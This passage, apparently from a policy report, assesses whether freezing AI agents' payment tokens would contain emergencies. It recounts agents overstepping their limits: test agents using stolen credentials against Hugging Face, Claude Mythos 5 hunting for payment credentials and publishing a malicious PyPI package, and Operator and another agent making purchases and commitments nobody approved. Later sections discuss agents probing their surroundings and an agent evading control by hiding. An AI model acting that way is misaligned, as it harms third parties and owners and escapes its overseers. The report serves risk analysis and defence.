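Agents came closest to making a purchase in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, when they used stolen credentials to create load balancers. These direct internet traffic, and cloud companies normally charge for them. Any charge would have gone on OpenAI's existing account, so the bank would have had no new card payment to refuse.

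A freeze would also have come too late, because the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July. OpenAI then stopped the tests, cut off network access and removed the accounts the agents had created. Those measures worked because they took away the machines and credentials the agents depended on.

One of the cases that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that month did involve money. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models attacked real organisations after a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address. The email providers it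 tried required a phone number, which cost money.

In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed. The model then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published its package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but it had already run on 15 outside systems.

Roughly 260 of the model's 1,881 recorded actions, or about a seventh, went into searching for a phone number, including attempts to get money. The lack of money delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. Freezing agent tokens would have made no difference, because the model had none. If it had held one, it might have bought a number almost at once. This is a good reason to exclude usable payment credentials from security tests, which is easier and more reliable than freezing them later.

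Anthropic mentions no attempt to pay in the other two incidents it disclosed in July. The models got in through weak passwords, an exposed debug page and other basic flaws. Someone also has to notice an attack before they can order a freeze in response. The earliest of these attacks dates from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, and the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

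### Purchases nobody approved

In the clearest case of an unauthorised purchase, Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs and gave it his logins for grocery delivery services. He didn't realise that this also gave it access to the cards he had saved there. A few minutes after he walked away from his computer, his card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart, and the eggs later arrived at his door.

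The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* reports that Operator made the $31.43 purchase despite a safety rule. Fowler learned of the purchase from the alert, which didn't stop it. A freeze on agent tokens wouldn't have stopped it either, because Operator paid with a stored card.

Other reports are less detailed. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026) records unauthorised card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw but gives no amounts. *The AI Sent to Work Alone Returns with a $6,500 Bill* (2026), a second-hand blog account, describes an agent that ran up $6,531 in Amazon cloud charges in May 2026. Its owner had set no spending limit. If the story is accurate, refusing the card at the end would still have left the owner in debt to Amazon, because the charges were billed in arrears.

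The largest sum is $31,000, in a New York Times story retold by the software vendor CommBox. An agent that was supposed to arrange a meeting at Davos agreed to a sponsorship without asking its owner. A freeze might have blocked the payment but left the owner to dispute the agent's promise to pay.

Ordinary website checks sometimes hinder agents by accident. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes an experiment in which the mathematician Hannah Fry gave an agent a real credit card. The agent used up $100 trying to buy paperclips and could not get past the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It also leaked passwords, which no payment control would have prevented.

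None of these losses comes close to an emergency. The case for a freeze rests on what could happen if the same mistake affected a million agents at once, and nobody has yet recorded such an event.

### Three emergencies compared

The value of a freeze depends heavily on the kind of emergency. Criminals have two rows in the table because the value also depends on whose agents they are using.

| Situation | What a freeze prevents | What it leaves running | Who else it harms |
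|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes one company's agents overspend | Most of the unwanted purchases after it takes effect | Cancellations, messages and promises that need no payment | Customers whose agents work properly |
| Criminals take over a company's agents | New charges to its customers' cards | Theft of customers' data | All the company's customers |
| Criminals run agents of their own | Very little | Purchases with stolen cards or stablecoins, and hacking | Honest users, if officials freeze every labelled agent |
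| An agent acts against its developer's wishes | Purchases with agent tokens | The agent itself, on any machine it can already use | Shoppers who use the same developer's products |

#### A faulty update

This is the best case for a freeze. The agents are registered, they pay with labelled tokens, and they aren't trying to avoid detection.

Suppose an update reaches a tenth of the customers of the hypothetical provider from earlier sections, and their agents start making a total of five unwanted purchases a second. The other customers' agents continue to make nine wanted purchases a second. If each purchase is $80, an hour's freeze stops 18,000 unwanted purchases worth $1.44 million and holds up 32,400 wanted ones worth $2.59 million.

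The freeze is probably still worthwhile. Most shopping can wait an hour, and customers can make urgent purchases themselves. Returning 18,000 parcels would take weeks, and some purchases, such as non-refundable flights, can't be returned. The freeze is harder to justify if it lasts for days, but by then the provider should have withdrawn the update.

Stopping only the faulty tenth of agents would be better, but the networks would need the provider's list of affected customers. Retailers could not easily identify the faulty agents themselves because, as Fortune (2026) points out, they may be unable to tell which agent they are dealing with.

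Customers may also get their money back without a freeze. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), US law typically limits customers' liability for unauthorised charges to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if they give adequate notice. A charge may not count as unauthorised, however, if the customer gave the agent permission to shop. American Express's cover for agents' errors would help some of its cardholders. When customers are refunded, someone else bears the loss, so banks and shops may want the freeze more than customers do.

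#### Criminals directing many agents

OpenAI expects criminals to copy the methods its agents used against Hugging Face, and calls such attacks "a credible near-term threat". A freeze would work well against criminals who had taken over a legitimate provider, because all the stolen spending power would depend on one company's credentials. Losing the service for a few days would be a minor inconvenience for its customers compared with the fraudulent charges that could otherwise be made on every stored card.

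Criminals who run their own agents have no reason to register them and can use stolen card numbers or stablecoins instead. Suitable tools may also be getting easier to obtain. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connections that let agents use financial services and found that a growing share of new ones let agents carry out transactions rather than only read data.

Freezing all labelled agents in response would be a mistake, because it would stop honest people's shopping and barely affect the criminals. Blocking the stolen cards would do more good, as would asking cloud companies to check new customers more carefully.

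#### An agent acting against its developer's wishes

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a freeze is least useful here, because the agents already had machines to run on and were good at finding credentials. Newer models still show this kind of behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models about 30 per cent.

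A freeze could also stop the wrong agents. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If ChatGPT Wallet had existed in July, blocking its tokens would have stopped ChatGPT users from shopping without affecting the attackers.

A freeze would matter more if an agent had left its developer's machines and had to keep renting others. It might then shut the agent down gradually, as bills went unpaid and credit ran out. This would work only if the agent paid with credentials that the payment networks could recognise, and an agent in hiding would have good reason to avoid those.

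A freeze could also make an agent behave worse. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more when the tools they expected to use didn't work. The Hugging Face test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A freeze would similarly leave an agent with a shopping task and no proper way to finish it. The agent might then try a card saved on a website, or somebody else's account.

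The risk is probably small for ordinary shopping agents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Even so, a provider that still controls its agents should tell them to abandon their purchases when a freeze begins, so they don't treat declined payments as problems to solve.
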